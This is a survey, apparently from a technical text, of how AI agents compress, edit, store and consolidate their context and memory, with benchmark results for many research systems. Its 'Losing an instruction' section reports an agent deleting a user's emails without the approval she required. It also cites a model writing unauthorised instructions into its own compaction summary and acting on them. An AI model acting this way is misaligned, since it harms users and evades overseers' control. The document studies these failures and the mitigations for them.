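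The trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 80% of questions correctly when the text was 7,000 tokens long and 71% when it was 3.5 million. On tests of finding particular facts in 512,000 tokens of text, it averaged 98%, compared with 40% for the same procedure without the training. However, MemAgent has the question while it reads. During a longer task, it is often unclear what information an agent will need later, so choosing what to keep is harder.

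### StateLM: notes and deletion

*The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes StateLM, a language model trained to choose when to write or update notes and when to delete earlier messages from its context. The model can also build a search index for a long document, search it, and read passages. In a typical cycle, it searches the document, reads a passage, notes the important facts, and deletes the passage. The notes stay available until the task ends, and each deleted message leaves a short stub.

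The researchers first trained StateLM to imitate Claude Opus 4.1, which had worked through about 3,300 long reading tasks with the same tools. They discarded attempts that ended in a wrong answer or didn't delete text in time. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the proper form, and −1 for an answer in the wrong form or no answer. Overflowing the context window counted as not finishing, so it scored lower than a wrong answer in the proper form.

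The 14-billion-parameter StateLM, trained only by imitation and given a 32,000-token window, scored 84.2% on questions about novels and 64.4% on questions about long chat histories. The ordinary Qwen3 model from which Liu and colleagues built it scored 77.9% and 54.1% with a window four times as large. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, StateLM scored 51.3% and the Qwen3 model scored 5.5%, but the inputs averaged 552,000 tokens, far more than the Qwen3 model could read. Reinforcement learning raised StateLM's score on this benchmark only to 52.7%, a gain within the noise.

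StateLM also beat MemAgent on the novels and chat histories at the same window size. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with the standard method, compaction by a harness, so its advantage over that method is unknown. They showed that the tools alone aren't enough for a model of this size. When they gave untrained Qwen3 models the same tools and detailed instructions, even the largest answered at most 30% of the questions correctly, and the models often overflowed their windows.

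### Context Language Models: the context as a file

StateLM can delete a whole message but can't correct one line of it. In September 2026, Shao and colleagues removed this restriction by copying the live context into a file. The model edits the file with ordinary shell commands, and the harness uses the result as the context for the next call. A standard agent's context grows by the rule

c(t+1) = c(t) ⊕ f(c(t))

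where c(t) is the context at turn t, f(c(t)) is the model's output and ⊕ means "followed by". A Context Language Model (CLM) produces the next context directly:

c(t+1) = f(c(t))

In one test, the model had to keep a Sudoku board up to date as moves arrived. When the board was stored in a file, the model could change a single cell, while methods without such editing required rewriting the whole board. In other tasks, models wrote loops to delete useless search results and kept a scoreboard of several helper agents.

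Existing models could do this without further training. The main baseline was compaction in the style of OpenAI's Codex. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.6-27B with a 32,000-token limit scored 59.4% as a CLM and about 53% with compaction, and the CLM used 21.5% less computation. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the two scored the same, and the CLM used about 30% less computation.

Free editing seems to help performance most when the context window is small. On ten software-optimisation tasks that ran for up to 12 hours each, the same model scored 44.6 as a CLM and 42.3 with compaction when the limit was 32,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, compaction scored slightly higher (47.8 against 47.3), though the CLM still used 36% less computation.

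Shao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with reinforcement learning. The main reward was for a correct answer, and as in MemAgent, every step of an attempt received credit based on the attempt's result. Rewarding edits directly would have encouraged the model to delete text for no reason, so they instead gave successful attempts a small bonus for efficiency. If c is an attempt's resource use and c̄ is the average for successful attempts in its group, the bonus is proportional to (c̄ − c)/c̄. Before weighting, a successful attempt that uses half the average gets 0.5, and one that uses 1.5 times the average gets −0.5.

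Training raised the CLM's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 28.8% to 42.5%. It also raised the accuracy of the same model with compaction, from 34.7% to 42.1%, so the CLM's remaining advantage was its 39% lower cost. A CLM will also follow written advice about managing its context, and another model can improve that advice by trial and error.

### Native Context Editing: edits in the model's output

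*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li et al., October 2026) presented Native Context Editing (NCE), which adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary so that it can edit its context as it writes its normal output. Every tool result and user message becomes a numbered block, and the model can drop blocks, rewrite one, or append a new note. Software between the model and the harness carries out the edits and removes the editing commands from the model's output, so Claude Code and other harnesses can use the model without being modified.

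NCE uses supervised training, with no reward. Deng and colleagues started from nearly 180,000 recorded agent trajectories, which contained no edits, and had the language model GLM 5.3 add them in two roles. As an "offline teacher", it read the whole trajectory and decided when each block was no longer needed. The earliest safe time for an edit was

r = max(k, λ)

where k is the turn of the event that, according to the teacher, ended the block's use, and λ is the last turn at which a distinctive string from it, such as a file path, reappeared in the agent's actions. In one trajectory, the teacher judged a message confirming a file edit to be finished with at turn 8. The file's path came up again at turn 11, so the message had to stay until then.

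GLM 5.3 acted as an "online teacher" and wrote the actual edits using only the information the agent would have had at that point. With two teachers, 5% of trajectories contained a summary with information from the future, compared with 30% when a single teacher read everything and wrote the edits in one pass.

The table shows results for the LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse model with a 256,000-token limit. The tool-call version was trained on the same edits but made them through ordinary tools.

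| Benchmark | Harness compaction: success (%) | Edits as tool calls: success (%) | NCE: success (%) | NCE's token use relative to compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 38.2 | −31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.2 | 62.4 | 70.0 | −34% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.0 | 54.3 | 62.3 | −44% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 39.4 | 39.7 | 44.9 | −32% |
| Average | 48.3 | 47.3 | 53.9 | −36% |

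A second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 52.4% to 56.9% on average while using 15% fewer tokens. The compaction baselines used the models without the extra training. For LongCat, the weak results of the tool-call version suggest that extra training doesn't explain the gain, but there was no such control for Qwen.

Each figure comes from a single run, and on Terminal-Bench the gain is five tasks out of 89. With a 128,000-token limit on that benchmark, NCE solved 31 tasks, compaction solved 23, and a simpler method, in which the original model shortens each old tool result, solved 29. These results leave it unclear how much the special vocabulary adds beyond removing stale results early.

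### The cost of changing the middle

A model computes intermediate values for each token it reads and uses them when processing later tokens. The server keeps these values in a cache. Each token's values depend on all the text before it, so an agent that only adds text at the end can reuse the whole cache. If the agent changes token 40,000 of a 160,000-token context, the server has to reprocess the 120,000 tokens after it, even though their text is the same.

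Suppose reading a cached token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one. If the agent deletes a 4,000-token result at that position, the server must reprocess the remaining 116,000 tokens, which adds the cost of 104,000 new tokens to the next call. Each later call saves the equivalent of 400 new tokens, so it takes 260 further calls to recover the added cost. Deleting 100,000 of the 120,000 tokens adds only 8,000 to the next call and saves 10,000 on each later call. Editing rarely and removing a lot at once is therefore much cheaper. Compaction does this by default, because it leaves the server only a short summary to process after the system prompt.

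Self-GC estimates the benefit before it applies a plan:

benefit ≈ N(C − C′) − L_cache − L_GC

N is the expected number of later calls, and C and C′ are the average input costs per call before and after the edit. L_cache is the cost of the lost cache, and L_GC includes the call to the second model. For the small deletion above, C − C′ is 400 and L_cache is 104,000. Hao and colleagues estimated from production data that an immediate edit is worthwhile if it removes more than 30% of the context. Self-GC can hold a smaller edit until the cache expires or the agent reaches a new task.

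Shao and colleagues calculate that an edit halfway through a 20,000-token context makes the next turn take about four times as much computation for Qwen3.6-27B. Their computation figures already include this, so shorter contexts save CLMs more computation than reprocessing adds. They also developed Suffix Cache Reuse, which keeps the cached values of unchanged text after an edit and adjusts their positions. This is approximate because those values still reflect the text the agent removed. On BrowseComp-Plus, it reduced computation by 35% with no loss of accuracy. Most of the extra reuse came not from the agent's edits but from turns where chat software routinely removed the model's old reasoning, which also disrupts the cache.

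NCE limits the problem by grouping its edits. The average task had 45 edit commands in 1.9 turns, and reprocessing added 0.2–0.4% to the running time. However, the 36% token saving counts cached and new tokens equally, so the saving in money could be quite different.

### Losing an instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to take no action until she approved. It began deleting emails without her approval. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote in a post, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the agent "lost my original instruction."

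*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", the model deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary omitted the instruction. Across a broader set of tests, summaries and simpler compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of such constraints.

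Summaries focus on the goal and the next steps, and they easily leave out instructions not to do something. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in their program-building tasks, which had three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction lost instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore lose a rule without its benchmark score falling.

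Compacting the context earlier may help, since Wang and colleagues found that constraints survived much more often when the original text was short. But the agent would then write more summaries, and each one could drop a constraint.

Selective editing can avoid some of these losses. In one of Hao and colleagues' sessions, a user had repeatedly warned the agent not to replace a table's header. Folding the oldest turns hid the warning behind a summary, while Self-GC deleted the failed attempts and kept the warning visible. Deng and colleagues found that only 1.2% of NCE's deletions and rewrites removed a distinctive string, such as a path or number, that the agent later used without being able to see it. Their check would miss the loss of a sentence like "wait for my approval". CLMs can rewrite anything in the file, including the user's instructions. Shao and colleagues also cite a September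 2026 OpenAI report of a model that added unauthorised instructions to its own compaction summary and later acted on them.

The most direct protection is to store constraints outside the text that gets compacted. A rule in the system prompt survives because the harness inserts that prompt again each time, and a file that outlasts the session can serve the same purpose. For instructions given in conversation, Wang and colleagues built a separate program that extracts them and attaches them to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them. The model may still disobey an instruction that is in its context. In the inbox test, the agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction.

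## Writing and retrieving memories across sessions

An instruction that survives compaction still disappears at the end of the session unless the agent or its harness has saved it to a memory store. Systems that learn through such a store mostly follow the same cycle. After a task ends, a person, a test or a model judges the outcome. A model then extracts a lesson, the harness stores it, and the agent retrieves it during a later task. If the lesson becomes wrong, the agent has to correct or delete it. Any step can go wrong, and later steps rarely repair an earlier mistake.

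### From a finished task to a stored entry

In the Redis example, Monday's agent can check its work reliably, because the tests either pass or fail. Most tasks have no such check, so many systems ask a language model whether the agent succeeded. If the model approves a failed attempt, the system will extract a lesson from it as though it had worked.

The extraction step also has to find the right cause. A careless summary of Monday's transcript could name the edit to the connection code as the cause, even though the agent undid that edit. Extraction can make a statement sound more certain or more general than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memory stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Among stored proposals that nobody had acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. OpenJarvis kept the limits on where a proposal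 applied in only 4–11% of cases. For example, a remark like "we could skip the API tests until the release" might be stored as "the team skips the API tests".

Even correct solutions can produce harmful lessons. In an experiment in *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of ARC-AGI puzzles fell from 100% without memory to 54% with lessons distilled from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. As one precaution, the prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) requires the model to list evidence for every lesson, and allows high confidence only if several independent episodes support the lesson.

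The simplest way to store a lesson is to append it to memory, but this leaves outdated entries in place. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) gives the example of a project whose deadline moves. The memory then contains both "Deadline: March 15" and "Deadline UPDATED: April 20", and a search can return either. Coding agents that keep their own notes often append corrections in the same way. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that the agents' notes only grew, with corrections added below wrong claims that were never removed. The agents coped because they could check a complete log of the game. Some systems clean up memory in a separate review between sessions.

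### What to store

A raw transcript of Monday's session would preserve everything, including the failed edit, but it would be long and mostly useless on Friday. A fact such as "API tests need a local Redis instance" is short and easy to check, but it applies to only one project. A strategy such as "when a connection fails, check that the required services are running before changing the code" could help in other projects, but it doesn't specify which services are required.

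The agent could also save a script that starts Redis and runs the tests. Running the script shows whether it still works, whereas an outdated note looks the same as a correct one. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, 1,979 of the agents' 4,907 scripts opened the game log, so they could work out facts from it each time they ran. Nothing tested the claims in the agents' written notes this way.

### Finding the right entry

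If the store is small, the harness can load all of it at the start of a session, as Claude Code does with the first part of its index. For a larger store, many systems use similarity search. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have lists pointing in similar directions. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

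cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b is found by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of a · a. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "Which port does the test Redis use?" has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5, and the store contains three entries:

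| Entry | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: "The API tests use Redis on port 6379" | (5, 12) | 63 / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
| June: "Redis has moved to port 6380" | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| May: "Invoices show prices in euros" | (12, −5) | 16 / (5 × 13) | 0.25 |

The search correctly ranks the invoices last, but it ranks the outdated port first because the formula measures only how close the texts are in meaning, not which entry is newer or true.

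The agent can also search its memory itself, opening files by name or writing queries. It can search again halfway through a task, when it knows more about the problem, but it has to recognise that a search would help.

### Anthropic's memory tool

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which the agent looks through its own files. The developer provides a directory called /memories, where Claude has six commands: view a file or directory, create a file, replace text, insert text, delete, and rename. The developer's application carries out the commands, so the developer chooses where to keep the files. The tool does not use embeddings or require a particular format for notes.

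The system prompt instructs Claude to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The application returns the names and sizes of files up to two levels deep. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help with a customer's ticket. The directory contains a file of customer service guidelines and another on refund policies, and Claude opens the guidelines. Good file names matter in this design because Claude may never open a useful file with a vague name.

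To correct a note, the model gives the old text and its replacement. The command fails unless the old text appears exactly once, which helps prevent edits in the wrong place, but nothing checks whether the new text is true.

The same instruction tells Claude to record progress as it works, because its context could be reset at any moment. This protects the work from an interruption, but the model writes some notes before it knows whether its approach succeeded. For long software projects, Anthropic advises marking a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test. It also suggests limiting the size of memory files and periodically deleting those that have gone unread for a long time, though this won't remove a false note that the agent reads every day.

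### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole cycle without outside feedback. It stores strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.

When a task ends, the model that ran the agent receives the request, the trajectory and the final state, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It then receives a second prompt with instructions to write up to three lessons that aren't tied to a particular website or request. The lessons should explain why a successful approach worked, or identify the cause of a failure and suggest how to avoid it.

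The system stores each task's lessons with the original request and that request's embedding. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar earlier request by cosine similarity and adds the lessons from that task to the system prompt. The agent is also instructed to consider at each step whether each lesson applies. The system adds new lessons to the store without merging or deleting any.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 tasks from WebArena, which uses websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They compared it with Synapse, which stores past trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts common routines from successful ones. All three memories used the same retrieval method. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

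| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | – | 38.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | – | 57.4 |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified amount to 23 and 17 more bugs fixed. Agents also took fewer steps, mainly on tasks they completed. In the shop, the average successful attempt fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7. In one shop task, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the wrong date, while a stored lesson led the agent with memory to the full order history.

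In smaller tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shop tasks, the agent solved 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures lowered AWM's score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because it cannot mark a routine as something to avoid.

The agent solved fewer tasks when it retrieved lessons from more earlier tasks, falling from 49.7% with one earlier task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. It still did better than the 39.0% it solved without memory, but the extra lessons seem to have distracted it or contradicted one another.

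The judge was right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, and success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%. This is reassuring, but a real judge's mistakes aren't random. If it always approves the same plausible but wrong answer, the memory store will fill with lessons recommending that answer.

### Training a model to edit its memory

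In ReasoningBank, the model writes lessons but never revises them. Mem0, a widely used memory system, has a model revise its entries, but a model that hasn't been trained for this task can do it badly. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and, in a later session, another called Scout. The untrained model treats the second statement as a contradiction of the first, so it deletes the entry about Buddy and adds one about Scout.

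Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to manage stored memories. The model receives a new piece of information and the related entries, then chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. A second model, whose weights stay frozen at this stage, answers a question from the resulting store. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so nobody needs to label the operations. For example, if the store says Andrew adopted Buddy and he later mentions adopting Scout, a question might ask how many dogs he has. Deleting the entry about Buddy leads to a reward of 0, while updating it to "Andrew adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout" leads to a reward of 1. Memory-R1 also trains the answering model to pick the relevant entries from 60 search results.

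Memory-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning on just 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations. Using Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 62.7 out of 100 for correctness, as judged by another model, and Mem0 scored 45.7. A version that learned to imitate GPT-5 on the same data scored 58.8, so most of the improvement over Mem0 didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

A note may prove useful only many sessions after the model wrote it, so it is hard to tell which edit deserves the reward. Standard methods compare several attempts at the same conversation, but those attempts can reach a later session with different memory stores. If one attempt recorded a fact in session 3 and another didn't, the second may give worse answers in session 20 even if its edits in that session are better.

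Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, combine two rewards to deal with this. Let M_t be the store after session t, M_T the store at the end of the conversation, and Q_t the questions whose evidence comes from session t. The rewards for the edits in session t are

final reward = R(M_T, Q_t)
local reward = R(M_t, Q_t)

The final reward R measures how closely the answers match the references, minus a penalty if the memory store has grown too large. A note the agent writes in session 3 can therefore receive credit for a correct answer after session 32. But if the agent deletes that note in session 20, the missing answer lowers the reward assigned to session 3.

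The local reward avoids this by scoring the store immediately after session 3. The trainer reruns that session several times, each time starting from the store as it was before the session. It then calculates each attempt's advantage as in MemAgent and divides it by the standard deviation of the scores.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, using both rewards raised the average word overlap (F1) between answers and references on LoCoMo from 46.6 to 49.7 and reduced the share of required evidence missing from the store from 10.2% to 6.7%. The training schedule had a much larger effect. Yan and colleagues trained on conversations of up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. Without this gradual increase, F1 was 24.1 and 46.5% of the evidence was missing. The method also requires knowing which session contains the evidence for each question, information that benchmarks supply but a deployed agent would seldom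 have.

### Learning from ordinary feedback

A company that deploys an agent may have no reference answers, but it often finds out whether a case went well, and sometimes an employee corrects the result. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared these two kinds of feedback on 97 simulated banking tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

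In the "experience" condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid, but it couldn't assert a correct action that it couldn't verify. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In both conditions, it could save a lesson only after the conversation ended, so confident mistakes made during the task never entered the memory store. Each lesson was a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and later agents had to search for the rules themselves.

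The agent made four passes through all 97 tasks. In the last condition, each model read the finished "instruction" store that the other model had built.

| Model | Source of lessons | Success per attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3 | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0 | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's store | 28.9 | 51 |
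| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's store | 31.4 | 46 |

Corrections helped much more than verdicts alone, which helped a little. Mistral Large, though, was more consistent when it learned from verdicts. After a success, it succeeded on its next attempt at the same task 88% of the time, compared with 65% when it learned from corrections. With verdicts alone, the agent could only build on solutions it had found itself.

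The corrections contained the solution to a task the agent was about to see again, so the gain could come largely from storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the rules describe situations, that the customer's words vary between attempts, and that a different model could use the rules, though that model was solving the same 97 tasks.

The first round better tests whether lessons carry over to new tasks. By the later tasks in that round, the store held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet Mistral Large solved only 9 of the 97 tasks in its first round with corrections, compared with 6 without memory, a difference within the noise. The evidence therefore supports using memory for recurring situations, which are common in customer service, more than for unfamiliar ones.

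The feedback in this study was also always correct, unlike the feedback from ReasoningBank's judge. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

### When stored facts change

Memory can improve an agent's work, but the agent may also repeat errors in its notes. In tests of *Magnolia* (2026), an agent for computational chemistry, runs with memory passed all ten checks on one configuration task, while two runs without it passed one and four of them. In another task, the agent repeated an outdated setting from its memory until someone corrected the entry, and then it passed every check.

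In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested several memory designs on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance tasks. A user mentions a fact in one session, such as a refund amount, and a later task depends on it. In the hardest version, the user changes the fact before the later task. Agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier fact, because they had no other way to get it.

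Embedding search was good at finding single facts that had not changed. With GPT-4.1 mini, success rates in the three areas were 90%, 100% and 90%. After a fact changed, they fell to 70%, 35% and 45%, because the search returned old and new values without indicating which was current. A store that overwrote old facts scored 95%, 75% and 100%, and a summary that a model rewrote after every session did about as well. Adding embedding search to the overwriting store made it worse, because the search returned the old values again.

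Replaying every earlier transcript in order also worked, with success rates of at least 95%, because the agent could see which statement came last. An append-only store can therefore handle changes if it preserves their order and the agent reads all of it. Replaying transcripts was the most expensive method, and on the simplest customer-support tasks it cost 2.7 times as much as using no memory.

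Embedding search returned the current value in 55 of the changed-fact tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four points of failure, which helps to diagnose such cases. If Friday's agent again spends twenty minutes on the Redis problem, the note may no longer exist, the search may have missed it, the agent may have ignored it, or following it may not have helped.

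Outdated memory can also be worse than none. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that had to find their way past lethal squares using a remembered map. When the map was out of date, GPT-4o reached the goal in 14.4% of attempts and died in 74.4%. With the map discarded, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. An agent that trusts a wrong map walks into dangers it might have avoided by exploring cautiously without one. This mechanism is general, although GPT-4o is an old model and few tasks punish a single mistake so severely.

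These results favour overwriting old entries, but overwriting can also destroy correct information. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model sees the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and chooses whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Only 1.3% of the resulting answers were out of date. But the model also deleted facts about other people and things that the new statement didn't affect, and for 13.3% of facts the search no longer returned any version.

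Overwriting memory can also lose useful feedback within a single task. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory at every step with agents that only added to it. After an error message about an invalid action, only 25.6% of the rewritten memories still contained the message at the second step, and 0.8% at the fifth. The agents that rewrote their memory repeated the invalid action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agents that only added to it.

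A compromise is to keep the old entry but mark it as superseded. *MoM* (2026) recommends this because the model making the update may be wrong, and a deleted entry can't be restored. The agent normally reads only the current version, and the old one remains available as a record of where the current one came from.

The agent can also check an entry before relying on it. In the map experiment, removing the outdated entries raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, and a trained checker did nearly as well as one given the exact list of wrong entries. With two conflicting notes about the Redis port, the agent could try connecting to each port before running the tests.

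## Correcting and reorganising memory between sessions

An agent with two conflicting notes about a Redis port can check the port in seconds, but it can't test every note during a task. Many errors are also easier to spot later. When an agent writes a note, it has to guess what a future session will need, often before it knows whether its conclusion is right. A week of further transcripts may show that the conclusion was wrong, that the port has changed, or that no later task needed the note.

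Replacing old entries as new information arrives doesn't always solve the problem of outdated notes. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory and one that replaced old entries with new ones both scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

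Consolidation is a review of stored experience between sessions, in which a model corrects, merges and reorganises the notes. Anthropic calls it "dreaming".

### Sleep-time compute

The idea of using a model's idle time in this way comes from researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, point out that an agent often has a codebase or a set of documents long before anyone asks about it. Normally the model starts to reason only when the question arrives:

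T_B(q, c) → a

Here q is the question, c the context, a the answer, and T_B the model's reasoning with a budget B. Sleep-time compute adds an earlier step, S, in which the model rewrites the context without knowing the question:

S(c) → c′, and later T_b(q, c′) → a

Because c′ already contains useful inferences, the later budget b can be much smaller than B.

To test this, the researchers split mathematics problems into a situation and a question. The model first read the situation and wrote down anything that might be useful, then received the question. On both school-level and competition problems, it matched the accuracy of working without preparation while using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from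 the situation. On the school problems, working without preparation did slightly better when the model could use many tokens after seeing the question, possibly because the prepared text contained distractions.

Preparation lowers the total cost if several questions share it. Lin and colleagues assume that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. If preparation takes 10,000 tokens and reduces the reasoning for each question from 1,000 tokens to 200, one question costs the equivalent of 12,000 preparation tokens, compared with 10,000 without preparation. Ten questions cost 30,000 with preparation and 100,000 without. In their experiment, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 with ten questions per situation.

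The situations in these problems were fixed and correct, so the experiments tested preparation but did not test whether a model can correct errors. An agent's own notes may be wrong, and a model that draws inferences from a wrong note will add more errors.

### What a consolidation run does

The run begins with the transcripts, which can be far too long to read in full. According to finisky's *How Claude Dreams*, a separate agent in Claude Code therefore chooses keywords and searches for them. This takes less work than reading everything, but the agent can miss an event that it has no reason to look for.

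The model then compares the notes with the transcript. Monday's note might wrongly blame the connection code when the transcript shows that the tests passed once Redis was running. The model can rewrite the note and merge it with any others about the same problem. Claude Code's consolidation agent also has to replace words such as "yesterday" with a date, since the model may read the note months later.

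Once it has many notes, the model can organise them into a wiki of linked pages on different topics. A page on testing might link to one on Redis, which lists the sessions where the evidence is.

Finally, the model chooses what the harness will load at the start of each session. This material has to stay short because every session has to process its tokens, and a mistake in it affects every session. Poor selection can leave useful notes unused. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before each task. In 154 cases, a puzzle came back and the right rule was in memory, but the framework loaded that rule in only 40 of them.

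Developers can influence these choices. In *Agentic AI*, kenhuangus gives the example of telling Anthropic's dreaming service to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. That would keep the store tidy, but the service might also discard the discovery about Redis.

Consolidation can correct a note only if something in the record contradicts it. If a colleague moves Redis to another port and no agent uses Redis before the next consolidation run, the old port will still look correct.

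### Better notes from newer models

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on November 6, reports experiments on each of these steps. Two experiments concern the notes Claude models write as they work, before any later review. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a test in which Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question began a new session, and only a memory directory carried over. After answering, Claude learned the correct answer and could write a note for later questions.

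The best use of this feedback was to guess why an answer was wrong, test the guess, and store the result as a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing and filled its directory with untested ideas. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 recorded confirmed answers and corrections. Opus 5 was the first to complete all three steps, and most of its entries included a rule, the reason to believe it, and warnings about pitfalls.

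PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that memory raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about the same level. The newest models gained less because they already scored higher without memory.

Anthropic also tried giving the models specific rules about what to record. When the rule was to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory, probably because the rule excluded confirmed answers that later questions can build on. ReasoningBank did better with both successes and failures than with successes alone, so the harm seems to come from leaving successes out. More guidance did help an older model, Sonnet 4.6, which read its memory files less than half the time. Its score nearly doubled when Anthropic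 prompted it to read them first and test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read them nine times out of ten without being told to.

The other test used *Pokémon Red*, a game in which badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and 413 memory files in 225 folders. It had made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered, and these files went out of date as the game moved on. Around then, it started a fourth set of main folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

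With four badges, Claude Fable 5 had ten memory files. Nine were in two folders, and the main file held its current goal, its plans and its own rules for using memory. It recorded plans and tested tactics but not its money or position, which the screen shows every turn. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked immediately. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

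Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have won more badges with any memory, so the comparison can't show that fewer notes are better. A fairer test would run the same model with each kind of folder. For everyday use, Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, as the database test did.

### Correcting a wrong note

Anthropic used the same starting folder twice in a test of dreaming. In the Pokémon game Claude was playing, the player has to cross Mt. Moon from west to east. Near the western entrance, the player can drop down a ledge but not climb back up, and the ledge leads back to the earlier route. Claude used a Pokémon Center as a landmark and wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it therefore recorded the mountain as finished without having crossed it.

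A few steps later, Claude dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west, which fitted the incorrect note. It fell three times, wrote that it should stop going round in circles, and went back to an earlier city. By the end of the run, it still hadn't reached Cerulean City, on the far side.

Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude walked back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City.

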